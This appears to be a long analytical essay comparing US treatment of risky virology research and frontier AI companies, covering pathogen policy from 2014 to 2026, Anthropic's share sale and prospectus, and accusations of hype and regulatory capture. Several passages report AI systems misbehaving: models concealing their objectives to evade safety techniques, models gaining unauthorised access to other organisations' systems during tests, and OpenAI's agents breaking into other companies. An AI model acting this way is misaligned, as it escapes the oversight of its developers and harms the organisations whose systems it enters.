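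The insiders in both fields may also be right. Adamala and colleagues weighed the dangers of mirror bacteria against the benefits and the alternatives, and decided against creating them. The 156 virologists accepted in principle that some experiments fail such a test. A careful person could apply the same standard to all three cases and conclude that the ferret work should continue, mirror bacteria should not be created, and AI is extremely dangerous. But Relman and Inglesby, who signed the mirror-life warning, had both opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, so they at least did not think bird flu experiments were safe enough to be treated so differently.

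Cases where these explanations predict different behavior would be better evidence. If AI executives began to play down the danger after a government gained the power to halt frontier training, that would suggest that what they stood to lose by stopping mattered more than how far off the danger was. If they became guarded only after an accident that killed people, fear of blame would be the better explanation. In virology, the most useful case would be a leading laboratory that permanently gave up a well-funded line of research on an existing virus because its own scientists had decided it was too dangerous. Flu researchers came closest when they paused their work in 2012, but they always meant to resume it.

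## How have the public and governments treated the two groups?

The US government has restricted virologists, most of whom publicly defended their research, more tightly than AI companies whose own leaders call their work dangerous. The difference is fairly recent, because before Covid-19 officials mostly let virologists and their funders decide which experiments were too risky. By December 2026, officials had begun to demand more of AI companies.

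### US policy on risky pathogen research, 2014 to 2025

The New Atlantis attributes the 2014 funding pause to political pressure after that summer's laboratory accidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly shipped samples contaminated with H5N1 to another government laboratory. None of the accidents involved altering a virus to make it more dangerous, but they showed that even respected laboratories make mistakes. The pause covered experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

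A review process replaced the pause in 2017. If NIH or another agency thought a proposal might produce an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", it was supposed to refer the proposal to a committee in the US health department. The committee could only advise, and the agency made the final decision, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

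ASPR's official record, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, lists only four proposals that reached the committee. In 2018 NIH referred two flu projects that the pause had interrupted, and the committee accepted both with changes. NIH referred another in 2019 and funded only its safer parts. It referred the last in 2024 and funded none of it. The New Atlantis describes the 2019 project as approved with modifications, but according to ASPR the committee found its risky parts unacceptable. So the committee was stricter than its reputation, at least with the proposals it saw.

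Deciding which projects to send them was the weaker point. The coronavirus research that EcoHealth Alliance helped fund in Wuhan fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 review, so a project that many people later blamed for a pandemic received no special scrutiny. Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, suggested that it was excluded because the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so experiments on its transmissibility did not count as gain of function.

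The public knew little about the reviewers and had little chance to check these decisions. In 2023 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked the health department to publish more about who sat on the committee and how it applied its criteria. The department had not acted on the request by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, prompted by Covid-19 and concern about the American-funded studies in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. The policy would require special review for more experiments, but the final rules were narrower than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists, which suggests that researchers still had some influence. Zimmer and Mueller reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer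 than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. After President Trump took office that January, his administration reviewed whether to go ahead with it, and the 2017 process stayed in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. In May, Trump instead ordered a stricter replacement and a suspension of funding until it was ready. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

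The administration then missed its own deadlines. Nickels, the co-founder of Biosafety Now, had reviewed drafts of the new policy as an NIH contractor until the agency let him go in August. He told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the delay was "very disappointing". The magazine also found signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. The policy appeared ten months later.

### The July 2026 policy

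In its new policy, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work on a microbe or toxin that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
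- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

The government counts the creation of mirror organisms as making an agent more harmful.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and agencies can still fund it after a special review. The policy rules out projects with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires review for those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it gives no numbers for either, so the boundary is hard to draw.

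The scientist who leads a project first judges whether it is risky and must confirm that judgement in writing. If the work may be risky, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the scientist's declaration, and a single national review body then advises the agency on whether to fund the work. This body is supposed to draw on law enforcement, national security, ethics and public health as well as microbiology, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. Each year it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not risky. Virologists therefore still classify their own projects, but other people can now look for risky ones they failed to report.

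Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Anyone who finds that a project may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Mondaq warns that institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law the government uses to recover money from those who deceive it.

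In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. But the policy applies only to federally funded work, and the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop such research elsewhere. Laboratories that receive no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar checks, and could lose the chance of future federal funding if they don't. Scientists may still develop essential vaccines and drugs. In a public health emergency, or for national security, the reviewers can decide within 30 days.

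The policy gave officials until mid-October 2026 to set up the national review body and gives universities until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the reviews and the agencies' guidance are in place.

The ban did not follow a discovery that the experiments were useless or more dangerous than people had thought. In January 2026 GAO reported broad consensus that they could be dangerous, and found that they had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people. It found no broad agreement about how much they had directly contributed to vaccines or treatments. GAO relied mainly on commentaries, policy reports and interviews with eight experts, which is thin evidence, but the government had roughly the same evidence.

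### Mills's argument and the reply

M. Anthony Mills, who wrote the essay in The New Atlantis, thinks virologists brought much of this on themselves. In his view, experts can inform but not settle the question of how much danger a society should accept for the sake of knowledge, because it is moral and political. Virologists and their critics nevertheless spent years arguing about it in journals and government committees, mostly as a technical dispute over risks and benefits. Most people had never heard of the experiments, and virologists never made a strong public case for why taxpayers should fund them. Mills thinks an open debate would have forced virologists to compromise but might have produced a longer-lasting policy.

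An obvious objection is that Covid-19 and partisanship decided the matter. Arguing their case among experts had served virologists fairly well until 2020. The journals published the ferret papers, the funding pause ended, and the first two projects to reach the review committee were funded. Rules tightened after the pandemic, and stricter review became a ban after a change of president. Mills accepts much of this. He agrees that partisanship, conspiracy theories and disinformation played a part, and that the backlash "hardly requires explanation" among people who think an NIH-funded laboratory caused the pandemic.

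Partisanship explains the ban better than it explains the longer trend. The Obama administration imposed the 2014 pause, Trump's first administration lifted it, and the Biden administration wrote the stricter rules of 2024. Politicians of both parties were willing to restrict virology after Covid-19, but only the Trump administration imposed a ban on this scale.

Mills's account also doesn't explain why keeping the debate among experts hurt virologists more than their critics. Lipsitch and other critics argued in the same journals and workshops as the virologists, and the public had hardly heard of them either. Virologists were hurt more because they needed public money and public patience once a pandemic had made the danger easy to imagine.

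The history of recombinant DNA gives Mills some support, because the citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, accepted the research after examining it in public. But no pandemic followed to test their acceptance, and people who had accepted the ferret experiments in 2013 might well have changed their minds in 2020. Covid-19 probably made tighter rules inevitable, and virologists' failure to win allies outside their field made it easier for politicians to go further.

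Mills also worries about trust in scientists generally. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 9,600 American adults in October 2024, 76% still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests, down from 87% in April 2020. The question covered all scientists, so people could have answered it without thinking about anyone who alters viruses.

The government is also examining what officials and scientists did in 2020. Bhattacharya has asked the journal *Nature Medicine* to investigate whether Fauci, Collins and the British scientist Jeremy Farrar helped shape, without acknowledgement, an influential early paper that argued against an engineered virus, according to Head Topics' *NIH Demands Investigation Into Fauci and Collins' Influence on Landmark SARS-CoV-2 Study*. Kristian Andersen, who co-wrote the paper, has denied that Fauci prompted them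 to disprove a laboratory leak. A finding of misconduct would not settle where the virus came from or whether the ferret experiments were worth the risk.

### How Washington answered the AI warnings

Coxon's resignation post had passed 150 million views by mid-September 2026, and politicians responded within days. The Next Web reported that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because his department was in a legal dispute with the company over limits on military use of its models and was moving classified work elsewhere.

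Other officials took the warning more seriously, or at least made use of it. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to halt its planned sale of shares until the "whistleblower" claims were investigated. Democratic representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations of safety researchers and the escapes of AI models in promoting her FRONTIER Act, which would establish oversight of advanced systems. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced development until safety rules existed, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised his own pause bill.

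The number of AI bills was a poor guide to what Congress would do. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, but some would help the industry grow. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still struggling to agree and that Trump still opposed regulation. Trump had just said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

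Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord left open the possibility of later regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". This arrangement is weaker than the one virologists face, because a university that ignores the July policy can lose its funding.

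Oversight of AI companies had become less voluntary by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new office for AI, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also said that a bill requiring government approval before the release of an advanced model would formalize what the administration already did "in effect". If so, companies were already seeking permission for at least some releases, though no law required them to or set out how officials should decide.

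That bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, is one of three serious proposals for frontier AI, along with a draft called the SAFE AI Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced systems, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues consider remarkable. Unlike the July policy on pathogens, these powers would reach private companies that receive no government money.

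Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes some kind of AI bill more likely from January. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 more senators. Some Republicans also want rules for the most advanced systems, but it is much less certain that enough of them would defy Trump.

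### Why the government treated the fields differently

Insiders' testimony explains little of this contrast. If the government had believed the insiders, it would have left virologists alone and restricted AI companies. If it disbelieved both groups, it might have done roughly what it did, and Michael's remarks fit that explanation. But virologists defended their work before, during and after the 2014 pause. Their message changed much less than the policy did, so it can't be the main reason the policy changed.

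The AI warnings had some effect, since Trahan and other lawmakers used them to argue for their bills. Company leaders had named extinction as a risk in May 2023, but the stronger political response came only after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026 and Coxon resigned in September. Politicians may have needed an incident before they took the warnings seriously. The laboratory accidents of 2014 similarly helped Lipsitch and other critics of risky virology research.

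A better explanation is that the government has more control over research it funds. A president can restrict risky pathogen research by telling agencies not to fund it, but would probably need a new law, or an unusually broad reading of an old one, to stop a company from training a model. Private virology is also harder to restrict. The July policy imposes a ban on scientists with federal grants but mostly just encourages private laboratories without federal money to comply. Part of the apparent contrast between the fields is therefore due to the difference between public and private funding.

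The economic stakes also differ. Ending the ferret experiments would hurt a few laboratories and perhaps delay some useful discoveries, while slowing AI could hurt some of the country's most valuable companies. The Associated Press reported that Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market. That gives him a political reason to protect it even if he believes the warnings.

Rivalry with China pushes policy on virology and AI in opposite directions. Suspicion that a Chinese laboratory caused Covid-19 makes restricting virology seem sensible, and the July policy forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in "countries of concern". Trump considers the AI industry vital to global competition, so slowing it down raises fears of losing to China. But the same rivalry also justifies limits on selling advanced chips. In November, Lau and colleagues reported a bipartisan push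 for stricter export controls after a scandal over possible Chinese access to Nvidia's technology.

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, combined these motives in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He supported the ban on funding dangerous virology and saw AI companies heading toward a similar disaster. Yet he wrote that the government should not "under any circumstance" take the same approach to AI. He preferred mandatory incident reporting and thought any plan to pace American AI would be futile unless China did the same. He is only one commentator, but his position resembles the administration's, and he reached it while taking the AI warnings seriously.

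The memory of Covid-19 must also matter. Whatever its origin, the pandemic killed millions of people, so voters can easily imagine what a laboratory accident might do. AI has caused nothing comparable. But memory of the pandemic can't explain everything, because officials paused virology funding in 2014 after accidents that had started no outbreak. They could do so easily because they already controlled the money.

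The government's treatment of AI within biology helps separate some of these explanations. Its July policy bans certain laboratory experiments but lets researchers design dangerous organisms on a computer, provided they don't make them and no foreign entity of concern is involved. The government set up a group to monitor this design work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A year earlier, the administration had warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. The same officials were considering the same kind of catastrophe, with Covid-19 equally fresh in memory, but they still treated computer design more leniently than laboratory experiments.

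That choice can reasonably be defended, because a computer model can't infect anyone by accident and the ban applies as soon as a federally funded researcher proposes to build what the model has designed. But this protects only against researchers who follow the rules. The administration had warned about people who would not, and a published design could help them even if its author never entered a laboratory. A desire to protect a promising industry probably influenced the exemption, though the policy does not give that as a reason.

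### Public opinion and persuasion

Voters cared about AI in November 2026, but it is hard to tell what worried them. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so someone angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers, but these are better evidence of concern about land, power and water than about superintelligence. Axios noted that even before Coxon's post, Americans were "already souring on AI" over jobs, power bills and data centers.

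Fear of extinction was also common before the best-known warnings. When YouGov asked American adults in April 2023, a month before company leaders signed the extinction statement, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. Someone with only mild worries could answer "somewhat concerned" and still not want to give up any of AI's benefits. Still, the companies' leaders were not the only cause of the public's anxiety.

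Insiders and the public may also interpret the same number differently. Axios suggested that inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most people would compare it to a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. The warnings therefore alarm outsiders more than some insiders intend, although Hubinger and Nanda evidently mean that extinction is a serious possibility.

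Such warnings might persuade people because they seem to go against the speaker's own interest. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a convicted criminal's views on the justice system. He was unconvincing when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Readers apparently reasoned that he must have had some other reason for arguing against his interest, such as believing what he said.

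An AI executive who asks for regulation appears to argue against self-interest, like the criminal who wants tougher courts, while a virologist who defends a grant appears to argue for it, like the criminal who wants lenient ones. Borelli reasoned similarly, writing that when "the people who stand to benefit the most from an unregulated tech boom" demand government intervention, ordinary people should take heed.

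The effect should disappear if listeners think the speaker gains from the warning, and many people dismissed Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale. Virologists' reassurance may persuade few people even when it is correct.

Changing someone's mind about a danger is also easier than changing what a government does about it. The 1966 experiment measured readers' opinions, and no reader had to vote on a law or give up anything. Borelli believed the AI employees who signed the July letter and still rejected a ban. Cruz was frightened by the risk, but a senator who fears a technology may still prefer that it be American rather than Chinese.

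## Are the warnings hype, and was the defence self-serving?

Critics of AI insiders suspect them of exaggerating the danger, either to make their products sound powerful or to frighten politicians into passing rules that burden smaller rivals. Critics of virologists suspect them of playing down the danger of their research to protect their grants and reputations. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but each suspicion can be tested against who speaks, when, and what they do in private.

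| Suspicion | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI warnings are hype | They come mainly from people with shares and peak when companies raise money | People with nothing to sell gave the same warnings, before the companies existed or after leaving them |
| AI companies want regulatory capture | They back rules that hurt smaller rivals and fight rules that bind themselves | They back rules that mainly bind themselves |
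| Virologists were protecting themselves | In private they took seriously what they dismissed in public | Private and public views match, or new evidence explains the change |

### Do the warnings sell AI?

If a company's leaders say that its technology could one day kill everyone, customers may conclude that it can do almost anything. OpenAI gave sceptics a good example in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. That November it released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been sincere, but it also got a lot of press coverage and made OpenAI better known.

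Some people who warn of catastrophe own large stakes in AI companies. Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at its November 2026 IPO price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to charity, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported, but each would still have billions left.

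But shareholding is a poor guide to who gives warnings. Zuckerberg's fortune depends on a company that builds frontier AI, yet he is much less alarmed than Amodei. Bengio, who does warn of catastrophe, has spent most of his career at a university. The typical respondent to AI Impacts' surveys of the wider field put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more.

People without shares can benefit in other ways, such as through attention or grants from philanthropists who worry about AI. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) says a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon after he resigned. That may help explain how his warning spread so far, but it doesn't show whether he believed it.

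The warnings are also much older than the companies. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a very intelligent machine could design still better ones, but he was optimistic only if the machine stayed docile enough to be controlled. Neither man had an AI product to sell, and Legg and Altman both first warned publicly before their companies had products.

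Altman's private correspondence from that period fits what he said in public. In May 2015, more than six months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly nobody could. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email, released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, suggests that Altman's worry was real, but it also shows that he was already thinking about how to beat a rival.

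The timing of fundraising is harder to interpret, because frontier companies raise money so often that almost any warning will fall close to a deal. For example, Anthropic announced a $450 million investment in May 2023, a week before Amodei signed the statement on extinction. Supporting the accusation would require showing that warnings are more frequent just before companies raise money than at other times.

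The most suspicious case is from September 2026, when Coxon and his colleagues gave their warnings about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic responded by stressing its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If it had wanted the fear as advertising, it could have welcomed the attention instead. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models, which Anthropic was selling, remained low.

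Former employees have kept warning about AI after they stopped being paid to promote a product. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. On the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares, Coxon joined a protest outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, a message that a company is unlikely to choose to advertise its products.

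Hype may still influence when executives speak and how dramatic they sound, but it can't explain why so many people with little or nothing to sell share the fear.

### What Anthropic told investors

If fear of extinction sells AI, Anthropic had reason to emphasise it to prospective shareholders. It published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Of the 335 pages, 93 concern risks. SpaceX, which went public in June, devoted 38 pages to them, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

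The length of Anthropic's risk section shows very little. American law requires companies to disclose their risks, and lawyers tend to list everything they can think of because investors who lose money may sue over an omission. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Madison Mills, Axios, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a danger to humanity, ran to 50,400 words.

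The content of Anthropic's S-1 is more unusual. The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended might decline. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also doubted the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents. Four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, although the company said it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

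This was still milder than what Hubinger and Marks had said in September. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. He thought it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers apparently did not think talk of extinction would raise the share price, which counts against the hype accusation. But it is not flattering to Anthropic, because investors would have received a weaker warning than the public.

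The prospectus also suggests a less generous explanation for Amodei's frankness in September. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) argued that he could hardly deny Coxon's warning when a draft confirming the danger was already on file with the regulator. But this doesn't explain why he went further and published an essay calling for slower development, or why he had already been warning of catastrophe for years.

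Danger and commercial promise are closely connected in Anthropic's plans. According to thezvi, the core of its business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this. Coxon wanted to ban that same process. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that, on the day of the sale, Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could now drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. He was promising restraint while also advertising speed. He had given the earlier speed as 60, so even 90 would be a 50% increase.

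Anthropic told investors that its warnings could also hurt its business. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), its public positions had already drawn criticism from powerful politicians, and it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. It planned to continue its political advocacy anyway, and acknowledged that the rules it wanted could slow its growth relative to competitors. The hostility was real, since Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel", although companies have a legal reason to list such risks whether or not they expect them. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic are weaker evidence that its warnings hurt it, because that dispute began when the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully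 autonomous weapons, not over its warnings about extinction.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares jumped when trading began on 19 November, but by the close they had lost about half of their early gain (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Accounts of the day seem to disagree because they cover different parts of it. Constantin (2026) wrote *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* within about an hour of the first trade, when the price was near its peak. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) describes the fall that followed.

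| Time | Share price | Change from offer price | Value including shares promised to staff | Value of existing shares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, set the day before | $83.00 | None | About $1.5 trillion | About $1.1 trillion (calculated) |
| Opening | $111.50 | Up 34% | About $2 trillion | Up to $1.5 trillion |
| Close | $97.17 | Up 17% | About $1.75 trillion | About $1.27 trillion |

Investors who bought at the offer price made 17% on paper that day, while anyone who bought at the opening price lost about 13%. Part of the confusion comes from the two ways of valuing the company. The $2 trillion figure at the opening includes shares promised to employees and the $1.3 trillion figure at the close does not, so comparing them makes the fall look much worse than it was.

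The warnings did not deter investors, who ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*. The offer price was above Anthropic's original range of $70 to $78, the same article reported. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares rose on a day when the wider market fell by more than 2%. Several people had told Primack a few days after Coxon resigned that the sale was still likely to go ahead that year (*Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, 2026).

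There is little sign that the warnings attracted investors either. Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value followed revenue and the stock market. According to The Paypers, they valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, about a month after Coxon's post, then cut that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again after technology shares fell on 5 November. One analyst told Cybernews that some of the demand might reflect a fear of missing out.

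Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked in September how the lawyers would handle the risk of extinction. Investors might ignore that risk even if they thought it fairly likely, because if everyone dies, a cautious investor who bought government bonds does no better than one who bought Anthropic. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. The share price is therefore a bad measure of how seriously investors take the warnings.

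### Do the companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

The capture accusation is older than Anthropic's share sale. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to the one for Prohibition. Sincere Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol harmful, and bootleggers profited from it. He cast AI executives as the bootleggers, arguing that they would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

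That October, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main AI research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Wilcox repeated the charge after the share sale, adding that Anthropic recruits former government officials and lobbies for limits on chip exports to China.

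Regulation can work the way they describe. If every developer has to hire lawyers, testers and auditors, the cost will hardly affect a company worth a trillion dollars but could ruin a start-up. A licensing requirement could shut small companies out altogether. The accusers have their own interests, though. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Ng has founded several AI businesses, and Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the government.

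OpenAI's early conduct gives the critics some support, because Altman called for strict rules in principle after his company had tried to weaken a specific law. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to water down their planned AI law, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

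California's SB 1047 was a better test because it was a detailed bill that politicians might pass. Under the 2024 proposal, developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have needed safety plans and a way to shut a model down, and would have faced legal liability. Most start-ups would have had no obligations, so the bill offered little to companies that wanted to burden small rivals. It was roughly what the companies had asked for, so they had reason to support it if they sincerely wanted rules for the most dangerous systems.

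OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm and Ng opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies. Anthropic initially said it would support the bill only with changes, above all to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. Lawmakers accepted many of these changes, which weakened the bill, and Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Lansing's statement that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill is therefore fair only as a description of its initial position. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the largest models.

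This record doesn't fit the capture story well. Altman and Google DeepMind's Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI and Google fought a law that would have burdened mainly them and a few large competitors. The companies may have been waiting for a federal law they could shape more easily, but then the charge against them would be that they resist strict regulation, which is almost the opposite of Andreessen's charge.

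The companies split further in 2025. OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws, while Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban such laws for ten years. California then passed SB 53, which took effect in 2026 and requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed federal or European agreements as already compliant. Lansing calls SB 53 "far weaker" than SB 1047, and she has a point, since the law mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

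The accusers were also spending money on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a campaign fund of more than $100 million for candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

Anthropic's conduct in October 2026 is the critics' best evidence. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's representatives had been quietly showing lawmakers the company's own draft bill. It would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the findings and have independent evaluators check them. The government could ask a federal judge to block a model, but only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of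 killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, and the bill would override some state laws, including California's.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That is an overstatement, because the duties to test and disclose would still apply, and other laws already cover many harms. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But California uses that definition mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic proposed a similar one as the condition for stopping a model.

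The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Amodei had warned in September that AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. A judge might well decide that a danger six months away is not imminent, and by the time it was, the model could be in use everywhere. A company that believed its own warnings would have good reason to want officials to be able to act earlier.

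Anthropic also seems to have become less friendly to state laws. It wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". It could say that its own draft bill would be that law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The three most serious bills before Congress in December, including Trahan's, left stricter state laws in place. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive.

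Lobbying spending doesn't settle whether the warnings are hype. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, but it could have been lobbying for stronger or weaker regulation. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports, which hurt its rivals, mainly Chinese ones. The limits also hurt Nvidia, which makes many of those chips and was among the companies that together invested $26 billion in Anthropic alongside the share sale.

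AI companies have not captured the federal government, whether or not they wanted to. CNA reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and the Pentagon had banned the company in February. The record fits much better with a more ordinary accusation, that AI companies prefer rules they can easily accept. OpenAI has often resisted binding rules, while Anthropic has supported moderate ones and tried to soften stricter ones.

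That can be true even if the warnings are sincere. Amodei could honestly fear a catastrophe, honestly believe Anthropic is the safest company to lead, and support rules that help keep it in the lead. Andreessen allowed for this in his comparison, since he thought some people were both Baptists and bootleggers. If Anthropic benefits from a rule, that is a good reason to have someone else check the rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

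### The funder that was also an overseer

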